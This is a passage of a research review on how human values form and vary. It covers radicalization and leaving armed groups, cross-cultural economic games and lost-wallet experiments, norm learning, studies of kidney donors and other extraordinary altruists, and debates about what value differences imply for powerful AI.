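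Someone can be near the top of one pyramid and the bottom of the other. A man may think bombings are justified but do nothing about it. A woman may join an armed group because her brother is in it, or because she wants revenge or excitement, and pick up the ideology later. If this is right, an extremist movement doesn't have to change people's values before it can get them to do terrible things, and the people whose values it does change may not become dangerous.

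Research on risk factors partly supports the distinction. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2019), in *A Field-Wide Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Putative Risk and Protective Factors*, found that sociodemographic characteristics, which researchers study most, have exceptionally small effects, even in studies that didn't adjust for other factors, where effects usually look larger. Factors familiar from research on ordinary crime ranked close together. Radical attitudes were associated with radical intentions and actions. But *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, the same team's 2021 review, starts from two facts that any explanation has to account for: most people in the same circumstances don't radicalize, and most of those who do "remain inert".

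These findings are compatible because political violence is rare. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 people, 5,000 hold radical opinions and ten commit political violence, eight of them radicals. The risk is 8 in 5,000 for radicals and 2 in 95,000 for everyone else, so a radical is 76 times more likely to be violent. Yet 99.8% of the radicals have committed no political violence. Using an opinion survey to count dangerous people would overestimate their number by a factor of 500, while a count of attacks would miss nearly everyone whose values had changed.

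The same problem affects the studies of Nazi schooling, which measured what people thought of Jews and not what they did to them.

### Leaving

People can also give up violence without giving up the beliefs behind it. Researchers call giving up violence *disengagement* and giving up the beliefs *deradicalization*. A released prisoner who never commits another attack has disengaged, but he may still think his earlier attacks were right. A low reoffending rate would therefore be weak evidence that prisoners' values had recovered, since it could also reflect surveillance, age or the collapse of their groups.

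The LRA is a useful case for studying how people leave armed groups because so many of its recruits got out. Beber and Blattman found that, among those the rebels hadn't released, 61% ran away at night or while scavenging, 32% escaped during battle, and the army rescued the other 7%. Many long-term recruits described a moment of awakening. One young man said that when he grew up he saw that everything Kony said was false, because the government was still there and the people abducted before him had all escaped. Another noticed that the leaders kept the loot.

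In these cases loyalty had depended on promises, and it faded when the promises weren't kept. That fits Byrnes's argument that the brain unlearns a desire once it stops predicting reward. Beber and Blattman argue that many recruits stayed because they believed they had no home to go back to, so they recommend countering the rebels' propaganda and teaching children how to escape. But fear of the commanders was often realistic, and information alone wouldn't have removed it.

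### What cults and armed groups have in common

The Unification Church invited recruits and the LRA kidnapped them, but both separated them from everyone else and asked more of them in stages. A guest gave the church a weekend and then three weeks, while an LRA abductee carried loot, trained, and received a gun after three or four months on average. Each stage made it harder to go back. A student who has dropped out of university would have to explain himself to his parents, and a boy who has beaten a neighbour may be afraid to face the village. Approval also came increasingly from the group, as compliments in the church and as trust or rank in the LRA.

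The evidence is strongest for isolation. In Galanter's study, people who joined had weaker outside ties than people who held the same beliefs but left. Among abductees who escaped in Uganda, older ones were more likely to know where they were and to have planned their escape. The importance of gradual commitment is harder to establish because the least willing people leave at every stage if they can.

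The last part of the mechanism is supposed to be a shrinking moral circle, in which recruits stop caring about people outside the group. (Byrnes has his own account of how people dehumanize their enemies.) Kony's cleansing ceremony plainly aimed at this. But none of these studies measured how much recruits cared about outsiders both before they joined and while they were members, so nobody knows how often such efforts succeeded.

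### Whether capture destroys concern for others

On one optimistic view, cults and armed groups redirect people's loyalty and concern far more often than they destroy those feelings. If so, a recruit who kills for his comrades still has the capacity for concern he learned as a child, but the group has changed whom he cares about.

The studies of Uganda are good evidence that forced violence doesn't commonly destroy people's concern for others. If months of it commonly turned ordinary boys into callous men, the returnees should have been much more aggressive than their neighbours, and they weren't. Their distress is further evidence. Blattman and Annan counted the kinds of violence each abductee had suffered or witnessed and the kinds he had committed. Distress was 0.15 points higher for each kind suffered or witnessed and 0.27 points higher for each kind committed. One youth whom the rebels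 had forced to kill his brother kept dreaming about him and sometimes saw him during the day. People who had stopped caring about their victims probably wouldn't react like this, although some of the distress may have been fear of revenge.

The evidence for redirection is weaker. More than a third of those held for over two months said they never felt any allegiance to the LRA. They obeyed because they were afraid. This matters for the argument from human upbringing because a person who behaves cruelly at gunpoint shows that his values give way under pressure, which is a different failure from acquiring bad ones.

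The LRA committed atrocities, but its rules are also evidence against a general loss of restraint. *Women and Girls at War* (Annan, Blattman and colleagues, 2009) reports that the group had strict rules against raping civilians, while its commanders forced abducted women and girls into marriage. Both practices helped the leaders control their forces and protected them from HIV. Women and girls also took an active part in the group, some as fighters. Much of the LRA's cruelty was ordered, so its fighters' conduct is better evidence of what Kony wanted than of what they would have done on their own.

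These findings cover only people who got out. About a fifth of the abducted boys and men never came home, and nearly all of them are presumably dead. Some probably died trying to escape, while others may have been the most committed fighters. Kony chose his bodyguards from boys of 13 or 14, and the survey includes very few people who stayed with him for ten years from that age and learned how to value others almost entirely from the LRA.

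## Experiments and surveys across cultures

Most of the boys the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) abducted had already learned other rules at home, and the older ones could judge the rebels by those rules. Most children, however, grow up in only one society and learn its rules from almost everyone they meet. To find out how much people's values differ as a result, researchers have had herders, foragers and students play the same economic games, handed in "lost" wallets in hundreds of cities, and asked people in remote villages how they judge wrongdoing.

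### Two games

In the *ultimatum game*, one player gets some money, say $10, and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts an offer of $3, he gets $3 and the first player keeps $7. If he refuses, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer above zero, so the first would offer as little as possible. The *dictator game* removes the second player's right to refuse, so fear of refusal can't explain giving there, as it can in the ultimatum game.

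The *public-goods game* tests whether people will contribute to something that benefits everyone. In one version, four players get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If they all contribute everything, they end up with 32 tokens each, and if nobody contributes, they keep their 20. But if three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end up with 24 each and the fourth with 44.

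### Fifteen small-scale societies

Until the late 1990s, nearly everyone who had played these games was a university student. Students offer 40 to 45% on average in the ultimatum game and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the game in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries (*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, 2005). Players didn't know who their partners were and usually played for at least a day's wages.

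| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | Not comparable, because the researcher made up the offers |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |

Very low offers were uncommon in all 15 societies, but average offers varied far more than they do among students. When the researcher who had tested the Machiguenga repeated the procedure with graduate students in Los Angeles, the average offer was 48%. People offered more in societies where daily life involved more cooperation outside the family and more buying and selling. Machiguenga families are almost economically independent of each other, whereas the whale hunters of Lamalera depend on large crews of people who aren't close relatives. Age,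 sex, schooling and relative wealth didn't consistently predict what individuals offered.

A high offer may come from caution instead of generosity. Suppose everyone accepts 40% but only two people in three accept 10%. A player who offers 40% keeps 60% for certain, and one who offers 10% keeps 90% two times in three, which is also 60% on average. Someone who dislikes uncertainty would offer 40% even if she cared nothing for her partner. This explanation fits Henrich and colleagues' finding that average offers in several societies were just high enough that nobody seemed likely to refuse them.

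The dictator game is better evidence of generosity. The Orma of Kenya gave away 31% of the money on average, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. These averages are close to those of students, but students most often give nothing, and few or none of these players did.

The society a player came from accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. Most of the rest was between people in the same society, though some of it is presumably chance. Even within one culture, the Hadza, offers averaged 40% in a big camp and 27% in the small camps. The differences between societies are real, but where someone grew up is a weak predictor of how much they will offer.

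Some players seem to have applied rules from everyday life to the game. The Gnau and their neighbours the Au refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused low ones. One explanation is that, in much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts the recipient in the giver's debt. A man who refuses 60% for that reason isn't less fair-minded than a student who accepts it, and his refusal is weak evidence of how much he cares about other people.

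### Punishing people who contribute

For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the public-goods game described above. Each group of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay one token to take three from another player. Nobody learned who had punished them.

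In every city, students punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much or more, which the researchers call *antisocial punishment*.

| City | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
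| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when punishment was not allowed, but students in Boston contributed nearly twice as much when it was. The gap between the most and least cooperative cities was 6.6 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it, and cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). So students in different cities differed less in their willingness to contribute than in how they punished. But the cities that later had more antisocial punishment already had lower contributions in the first round, before anyone had punished.

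Revenge probably explains part of this. A student who loses tokens for contributing too little can guess that a high contributor was responsible, and retaliate. But the link between receiving punishment and punishing cooperators was statistically clear in only seven of the 16 cities. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some people may also resent do-gooders or see strangers as outsiders. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging.

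Since the players were all students and strangers to one another, the experiment can't show how people in Athens or Riyadh treat their friends and relatives. It also compares only 16 groups, whose countries differ in many ways besides law and civic norms.

### Lost wallets

In both games, people know that researchers are studying them. Alain Cohn and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2019. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at the front desks of hotels, banks, post offices and other institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries, saying they had found them in the street. Each wallet was a clear case that showed the supposed owner's name and e-mail address. Some contained about $13 in local currency, and others no money.

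Receptionists contacted the owner about 51% of the wallets with money and only 40% of those without, although a selfish receptionist should be more tempted to keep a wallet with money in it. The rate was higher for wallets with money in nearly every country. In the three countries where the researchers also tested wallets with about $94, the rate rose further, to 72%. Receptionists there were also more likely to contact the owner if the wallet contained a key, which is valuable to the owner but useless to anyone else. This suggests that some of them were thinking about the owner. The researchers think people also didn't want to see themselves as thieves.

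Overall rates varied widely, with Switzerland and the Nordic countries near the top and China at the bottom. But people who don't e-mail a stranger may still be honest. When researchers in China later repeated the experiment there, the share of people who e-mailed was again low, but most had kept the wallet safe. The original ranking therefore partly reflects customs about what to do with lost property. The effect of adding money is better evidence because it comes from comparing people in the same country, who presumably share those customs.

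### Whether intentions matter

Societies also differ in how they assign blame. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, told short stories about wrongdoing to people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. In one story, a man takes somebody else's bag, on purpose or because he mistakes it for his own. Westerners judge the deliberate theft much more harshly. Intentions mattered substantially more in some societies than in others, and in some cases they made no difference.

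According to Medical Xpress (2016), people in every society studied gave some weight to intentions and circumstances, but those in the two Western societies gave them more. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the Western pattern may come from fairly recent cultural norms rather than human nature.

In a blog post, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that the study has serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. One possible problem is that listeners may not believe what a story tells them about someone's intentions. In a village where every thief claims to have made a mistake, people may treat a reported accident as an excuse. Even if the result is right, it concerns how people judge offenders. A woman who blames a man for an accident may do so because she cares about the person he harmed.

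### What societies agree on

In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases they found, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Pacific islands of Chuuk, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of anyone.

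This is strong evidence that societies rarely despise cooperation, but they could still disagree seriously about morality. The records didn't mention all seven kinds of behaviour in every society, and they don't show what people think is right when two of them conflict, as when a judge's brother is on trial. People can also restrict most of the seven to insiders, as when a recruit is loyal to his comrades but ruthless to everyone else.

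Societies can also agree on general principles while disagreeing more and more on other matters. In 2024 Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys of more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. National values had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, and the biggest split was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, however, had become more alike. Values can diverge even when countries are moving in the same direction. If acceptance of homosexuality rises from 3 to 8 out of 10 in one country and from 2 to 3 in another, both have become more tolerant, but the gap has grown from 1 point to 5.

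These surveys mostly ask about attitudes, not about how much people care about each other. A newer survey by Alexander Cappelen, Benjamin Enke and Bertil Tungodden comes closer to measuring this by asking people in 60 countries to divide hypothetical money between a stranger and someone from a group they belonged to. How equally people treated the two varied a lot, both between countries and within them. The survey measures differences in the moral circle directly, though respondents had no real money at stake.

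### How children learn local norms

In a study of eight societies published in 2020, Bailey House and colleagues examined when children begin to differ across societies as adults do. Adults' decisions about sharing tended to match what other members of their society said was right. Children in all eight societies became more responsive to new norms at similar ages, in middle childhood. Their sharing also began to differ between societies at that stage, as adults' sharing does. The readiness to follow norms therefore seems to develop in much the same way across these societies, although it leads children to behave differently.

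Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what makes this learning possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes an influential proposal by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich that people are born with psychological mechanisms specifically for norms. Suppose a girl sees her aunt scold a boy for eating before his grandfather. In their account, one innate mechanism detects the signs of a norm, infers that children must wait for their elders, and passes this rule to a second mechanism. The second stores the rule, detects when it applies, and makes her want to follow it and to punish anyone who doesn't. She is then motivated to follow the rule for its own sake, so she waits even when no adult is there to scold her.

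The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks much of the psychology behind following norms comes from culture. She compares it to reading. Humans didn't evolve to read, but a child who learns to do so acquires a specialised skill that works quickly and automatically. Similarly, Heyes argues, young children follow norms using general learning abilities, and later learn from the people around them how to think and talk explicitly about rules.

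A third possibility is that ordinary rewards and punishments are enough to teach the norm. The girl waits because people have smiled when she waited and scolded her when she ate early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a version by Matteo Colombo, in which the brain's reward-learning systems store norms as maps of what each environment rewards. Of the three accounts, this one is closest to shard theory and needs the least innate machinery. It can also explain why she waits when alone, if waiting has become rewarding in itself.

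However, simple reinforcement doesn't easily explain how quickly children learn norms. Preschoolers pick them up without explicit teaching, and by age three they object when other people break them. Few can have been rewarded separately for each objection. But that doesn't show the ability is innate, because a child could infer the rule from general patterns in what people do. Heyes's comparison also has a weakness, because many societies have had no writing but anthropologists know of none without norms. She could reply that every society teaches children to think about norms because no society could do without them.

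House's results don't decide between these accounts, because innate machinery could mature in middle childhood, and adults in many societies may also start to expect more of children at about that age. If Sripada and Stich are right, an attempt to reproduce human upbringing with a few crude rewards and a general learning rule would leave out whatever turns an observed rule into a motive. If Heyes is right, the learner could get much of that from other people. Either way, the learner might adopt cruel rules as readily as kind ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites suicide bombers as people whose norms have overpowered even the instinct for self-preservation.

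### If small differences in values are dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, has argued that human value is fragile. He thinks that if a very powerful AI had goals even slightly different from ours, it would probably create a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) why the same argument shouldn't make us afraid of each other.

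Suppose Ann values pleasure, while Ben values pleasure and variety. In their town they vote the same way on nearly everything, because parks, hospitals and good restaurants provide both. But if Ann controlled the whole universe, she might fill it with endless copies of the single most pleasant experience possible, which Ben would consider almost worthless. Their values lead to similar choices among familiar options, but to very different ones when Ann can search a much larger range for the best. This argument applies whether Ann is a human or a machine, so if it shows that an AI with slightly different values would be a disaster, it seems to show the same about most people.

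One response to moral variation is that people would come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Curry's findings suggest that people would start from similar principles, while Jackson and Medvedev's show that forty years of trade and communication didn't make national values converge. But neither study tested what people would think after long reflection.

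Carlsmith expects that many humans, even with enormous power, would do much better than an AI that turns everything into paperclips, the standard example in this debate. He thinks much of the danger in these scenarios comes from giving anyone unchecked power. People have never had identical values. They live together partly because they share some norms, and partly because laws, incentives and other people's strength stop any one person from imposing their own values on everyone.

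David Althaus, who studies risks of extreme future suffering, applies Carlsmith's argument more narrowly. He worries most about people with malevolent traits, such as psychopathy and sadism, and about fanatical ideologies. Sadists and fanatics may resist correction, because a sadist may be content with his desires and a fanatic regards doubt as evil. Unlike ordinary selfish people, they may also want others to suffer. In a small pilot survey, Althaus found that 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. This is weak evidence of what these people would do with power, because agreeing with a survey statement is very different from acting on it.

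Others think ordinary institutions limit the harm from different values. In the online discussion *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one commenter argues that the world already runs mostly on selfishness. A baker who doesn't care about his customers still sells them bread, and he has good reason not to cheat them, because he needs customers tomorrow and could go to prison for fraud. The commenter adds that if differences in values were so dangerous, ordinary population growth should alarm each of us, because it fills the world with people who don't share our values.

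Another commenter replies that this works only because most people care about each other to some extent. The 1% or so who don't already do a lot of damage, and if 90% were like that, employers, customers and business partners could hardly trust anyone.

The public-goods experiments support parts of both positions. Letting people punish each other raised contributions a lot in Boston but not in Athens, so the same institution can work well or badly depending on the norms of the people who use it. But antisocial punishment was less common where the rule of law was stronger, as we would expect if good institutions encourage good norms. Good norms could equally make the rule of law possible.

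Institutions also work best when nobody is too powerful to punish. Carlsmith points out that AI might upset the balance of power, and that people whose welfare doesn't matter to anyone powerful can expect to be treated badly. Althaus adds that other countries may not unite against a dangerous regime, since autocracies often help each other.

People with different values can still share the benefits of a powerful technology if their goals are compatible. One participant in the discussion imagines a world where each person wants plenty of food and doesn't care whether anyone else starves. These people could all agree to build an AI that feeds everybody. The plan would fail if some wanted their enemies to go hungry.

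## Comparisons of extraordinary altruists with other people

Almost everywhere researchers have looked, people will give up more for a close friend than for a stranger. A few people hardly make this distinction, and some of them donate a kidney to someone they have never met. About 4,000 Americans and more than 1,000 people in the United Kingdom did so between 2001 and 2022, according to *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper on children who independently become vegetarians.

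Psychologists call people who make a large sacrifice or take a large risk for a stranger *extraordinary altruists*. People who donate a kidney to a stranger go through an operation and a painful recovery, and their friends tend to find the decision odd, as NeuWrite San Diego's *Altruism* (2015) points out. It is hard to see what these donors get in return, so they are some of the best evidence that people can care about strangers for the strangers' own sake.

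### Brain scans of kidney donors

Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, studied psychopathy before she turned to altruism. She suspected that people who give a kidney to a stranger would differ from the average person in the opposite direction from psychopaths, especially in the amygdala. In 2014 she and her colleagues tested 19 such donors and 20 people who had never donated an organ. Participants looked at photographs of fearful, angry and neutral faces in a scanner, in four runs of 80 pictures.

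The kidney donors' right amygdalas were 8.1% larger on average and responded more strongly to fearful faces, according to Addington Word's *Right on* (2014), a repost of an article from *The Economist*. Their left amygdalas showed neither difference. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* adds that the donors were relatively good at recognising fear. In *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), Marsh and colleagues concluded that extraordinary altruism and psychopathy are opposite ends of a "caring continuum".

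These groups are about as small as those in the brain studies of psychopathy, so the differences may be exaggerated here too. It is also unclear why only the right amygdala differs. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a 2025 review, found mixed results for the amygdala but a consistent link between altruistic acts and activity in reward-related regions such as the striatum.

### How much donors value strangers

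In 2017, Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues compared two explanations of why donors help strangers. Donors might feel as close to strangers as other people feel to friends, or they might feel the usual distance but care more about people they don't feel close to. In one task, participants placed figures on a screen to show how close they felt to relatives, friends, neighbours and others. Donors placed them at almost the same distances as other people, according to a commentary by the psychologist Kalenscher (2017).

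The other task measured social discounting. Participants imagined a list of 100 people, from the closest to the most distant, and chose between keeping money and sharing it with someone on the list. Psychologists describe the results with a formula:

amount given up = V₀ / (1 + k × N)

N is the person's place on the list, V₀ is roughly what a participant would give up for someone very close, and k is how quickly her generosity falls as N rises. If V₀ is $80 and k is 0.05, she will give up $40 for person 20 but only about $13 for person 100. If k is 0.01 instead, she will give up $40 even for person 100.

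Marsh explained in an article from Georgetown University (2017) that the 21 donors would sacrifice as much for the hundredth person on their list as the 39 controls would for the twentieth. So donors seem to recognise strangers as strangers but value their welfare more than controls do.

Kalenscher accepted this as evidence of a genuine motive to help others but pointed out two weaknesses. The money was hypothetical, and the donors presumably knew the researchers were studying them for their altruism, so they may have chosen what they thought an altruist would choose. He also noted that empathic concern explained little of the variation in people's choices, which leaves it unclear why donors value strangers so much.

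In the 2024 study *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues addressed the first weakness by paying participants 10% of the amount in one randomly selected choice. They also added a harder test, in which participants might have to choose between $145 for their closest friend and an even split of $150 between that friend and someone much more distant. The 59 donors chose the even split more often than the 71 controls. The stakes were still only a few dollars, and the donors still knew why they were being studied.

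The same study also found that the donors' closest friends or relatives were more impartial than those of the controls. Donors may look for companions who share their values, or people who live together may influence each other. If the second explanation is right, unusual concern for strangers can spread from one adult to another, but the study can't distinguish between the two.

### Responses to a stranger's pain

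Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Marsh and colleagues looked for a possible source of this concern in 2018. They scanned 25 donors and 27 controls while the participants were in pain and while they watched a stranger in pain. The donors' brains responded more similarly in the two situations than the controls' did. But when participants rated their own empathy, the controls rated themselves just as highly, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. (AI researchers have since tried to produce a similar overlap between self and other in language models.)

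The donors also felt that the stranger was closer to their sense of self, which seems to conflict with the 2017 result. Sceptics argue that if a donor's sense of self includes the stranger, she is partly helping herself by helping him. The two studies may be compatible, because participants were asked about kinds of people in general in one and about a particular person whose pain they had watched in the other. Still, the evidence that donors help strangers while seeing them as entirely separate is less clear than it was in 2017.

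Another analysis, *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress in costly altruism*, used machine learning to test whether the brain patterns for one's own distress resembled those for a stranger's. The resemblance was stronger in donors than in controls when they simply watched a stranger in pain. This difference disappeared when the researchers prompted everyone to empathise. But when the stranger was fearfully awaiting pain, donors differed from controls both with and without the prompt.

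This difference between donors and ordinary people looks like a milder version of the difference between psychopaths and other people. That difference also mostly disappeared when experimenters asked for empathy, though in one study it remained for fear. Compared with donors, ordinary people may be somewhat inattentive to other people's pain but able to respond to it when asked.

### Six kinds of altruist

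Kidney donors could be unusual for reasons that have little to do with altruism, so Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) studied 347 altruists of six kinds and 207 controls in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists*. One of the six groups was heroic rescuers, who had all received a Carnegie Medal for risking their lives. About one American in five million receives the medal each year.

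| Group | People | More honest and humble than controls? | Less personal distress? | Less social discounting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney donors to strangers | 132 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney donors to a chosen person | 68 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humanitarian aid workers | 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heroic rescuers | 27 | Yes | Yes | Not clearly |
| Marrow or stem cell donors | 55 | Yes | Not clearly | Not clearly |
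| Liver donors | 12 | Not clearly | Not clearly | Yes |

Honesty-humility is a personality trait that includes unwillingness to exploit others for gain. Personal distress is a tendency to become upset for oneself in an emergency. Self-reported empathy, agreeableness and boldness did not distinguish altruists from other people as consistently as these two traits did.

Only 275 participants did the discounting task. The estimated discount rate, k, for people who had donated a kidney to a stranger was about a quarter of the controls', so these donors treated the hundredth person on the list roughly as controls treated the twenty-sixth. This is close to the 2017 result, but the confidence interval runs from about the eleventh person to the sixty-fifth. People who had given a kidney to someone they chose also discounted less than controls, so the pattern isn't limited to people who help strangers.

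Rhoads and colleagues also trained a statistical model to tell altruists from controls and tested it on participants not used to train it. Given one altruist and one control, it would rank the altruist higher about 76% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the groups clearly differ, but they overlap a lot. Many people who have never done anything extraordinary have the traits and preferences of a typical altruist.

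The altruists were probably not just describing themselves as the public imagines them. They differed consistently from other people on only one of six broad personality traits, honesty-humility. In two samples of about 200 Americans each, people expected altruists to differ on five of the six, including extraversion and conscientiousness.

### Rescuers of Jews

The Georgetown studies provide little evidence about how altruists grow up. The best-known study of their upbringing is *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), by the sociologist Samuel Oliner and the educator Pearl Oliner. They interviewed about 400 people who had helped Jews escape the Nazis and a smaller group who had also lived under Nazi occupation but had not rescued anyone.

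Rescuers were more likely to remember parents who reasoned with them about their misbehaviour instead of hitting them. Their parents had also put less weight on obedience and taught them that they had moral duties to all kinds of people. Teaching seems to have shrunk children's moral circles in Nazi Germany, so it can presumably enlarge them too.

But the interviews took place around forty years after the war. Someone who had risked her life for strangers might remember her parents as kinder than they were, or pay more attention to lessons that fitted what she later did. Parents who reason patiently with their children may also pass on genes for patience and warmth. And many rescuers acted only after being asked for help, so some of the comparison group may have been just as willing but were never asked. The interviews make it plausible that upbringing affects how widely people care, but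 they can't show how large the effect is.

### One continuum or several differences

Marsh's continuum could mean that people differ by degrees in how much they value others' welfare, with psychopaths near one end and donors near the other, and there is good evidence for this. Generosity falls unusually quickly with social distance in adults with very high psychopathy scores, and unusually slowly in donors. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, found that 61 donors cared more than 58 controls about avoiding harm but not about other moral concerns such as loyalty. The donors also agreed more strongly that people should help others impartially, but they were no more willing to harm some people to benefit others. Psychopaths tend to hold roughly the opposite views.

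A stronger version of the claim is that the same mechanism explains the whole range from psychopathy to extraordinary altruism. The article in *The Economist* compared this range to height. Very tall and very short people mostly have unusual combinations of the many genes that affect everyone's height, and altruists and psychopaths may similarly have unusual combinations of the genes that make most people moderately kind. None of the brain studies tested this genetically.

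The brain evidence doesn't show that extraordinary altruists are the exact opposite of psychopaths either. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review that accepts the idea of a spectrum from selfish to selfless, reports that psychopaths respond weakly to all emotional faces. Their exact opposite would respond strongly to all of them, but donors responded more strongly than other people to fearful faces and less strongly to angry ones. The brain evidence on psychopaths is also uncertain, since Larson and colleagues found no reliable amygdala deficit across studies.

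Heroism also complicates the supposed continuum from psychopaths to extraordinary altruists. *Psychopathy and Pride* found that people who reported more antisocial behaviour also tended to report more heroic behaviour, as earlier studies of students and other adults had. Fearlessness may help someone rob a shop or run into a burning house, but it is less useful for donating a kidney, which takes months of deliberation. The 27 Carnegie medallists were unusually honest and humble, so the most extreme heroes may differ from people who are merely bold, though the sample is small. Low personal distress could also be common at both ends of the continuum, in donors who stay calm enough to help and in psychopaths who aren't upset in the first place.

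*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* compares extraordinary altruists with effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, mainly by giving money. Some people may come to impartial concern through argument and others by feeling strangers' distress more keenly, so two people at the same point on the continuum could have reached it in different ways.

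### Who volunteers, and what comes first

Donors volunteer, and hospitals decide which volunteers to accept. If hospitals turned away anxious people, donors would be calmer than average even if calmness had nothing to do with altruism. But rescuers, whom nobody screened before they acted, also reported little personal distress. Rhoads and colleagues point out that comparisons with controls may understate the difference between altruists and other people, because people who agree to be controls in psychology experiments are probably more helpful than average.

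Circumstances also affect who donates. NeuWrite San Diego describes research by Brethel-Haurwitz and Marsh, which found that more people per head donated kidneys to strangers in American states with higher life satisfaction, even after adjustment for income, education and health. Angela Stimpson, one of the 19 donors in the brain study, was 42, single and wondering whether she had fulfilled her purpose in life when she heard about the shortage of kidneys. An equally caring person who never heard about the shortage could only have been in the study's control group.

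All these studies also tested people after they had donated. Giving away a kidney might change how someone thinks about strangers, or make them want to act consistently with the donation. Rhoads and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because altruists usually insist that they are nothing special. Testing people beforehand would be better, but researchers would have to follow hundreds of thousands or millions of people for a decade or more to include enough future altruists.

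An easier method is to study people already considering donation. Somers, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Predicting Costly Altruism Amongst Potential Living Kidney Donors*, used 500 questionnaires that people had filled in at a transplant centre before they either donated or withdrew. People were more likely to donate if they were older, were related to the recipient or saw the recipient often. But these people had a recipient in mind, so the results may not apply to people who donate to strangers.

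Brain damage provides better evidence about cause and effect. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, studied people with a rare disease that had damaged part of the amygdala. They were less generous than controls overall, and their generosity fell more sharply with social distance. Differences in empathy, personality or social network size couldn't explain this. So the amygdala probably affects how much people will give to strangers. But this doesn't show that a slightly larger amygdala makes anyone donate a kidney, because damage to the amygdala could reduce generosity even if normal differences in its size have no effect.

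### Pope's argument from selection

Pope sees human variation as good news, arguing that only about 10 bits of selection separate the median person from the most caring of 1,000 and that AI training can apply far more selection than that. A pessimist could instead see the variation as a warning, since the process that produced these donors also produced psychopaths.

One bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so choosing one person from 1,000 takes about ten bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). Pope thinks that if only ten bits are enough to find someone exceptionally caring, a training process that applies many more should be able to produce an AI that cares at least as much.

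But someone has to identify the most caring person. Suppose concern for others follows a bell curve. If researchers could measure it perfectly, the person they picked from a group of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on average. If they had only a questionnaire whose scores correlate at 0.5 with real concern, the top scorer's expected concern would be only about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, because the distance of the score from the mean is multiplied by the correlation. There is also about a 3% chance that this person would care less than the average person.

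| Candidates | Bits of selection | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected real concern if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 20 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

Each extra 10 bits of selection raises the expected level of real concern by less than the previous 10. With this questionnaire, researchers would have to test more than ten billion people, which is more than are alive, to expect to find someone whose real concern was 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Improving the measure would help more than testing more people. If its correlation with real concern were 0.8, the top scorer among 1,000 people would be expected to have real concern about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than for the top scorer among a million people with a correlation of 0.5.

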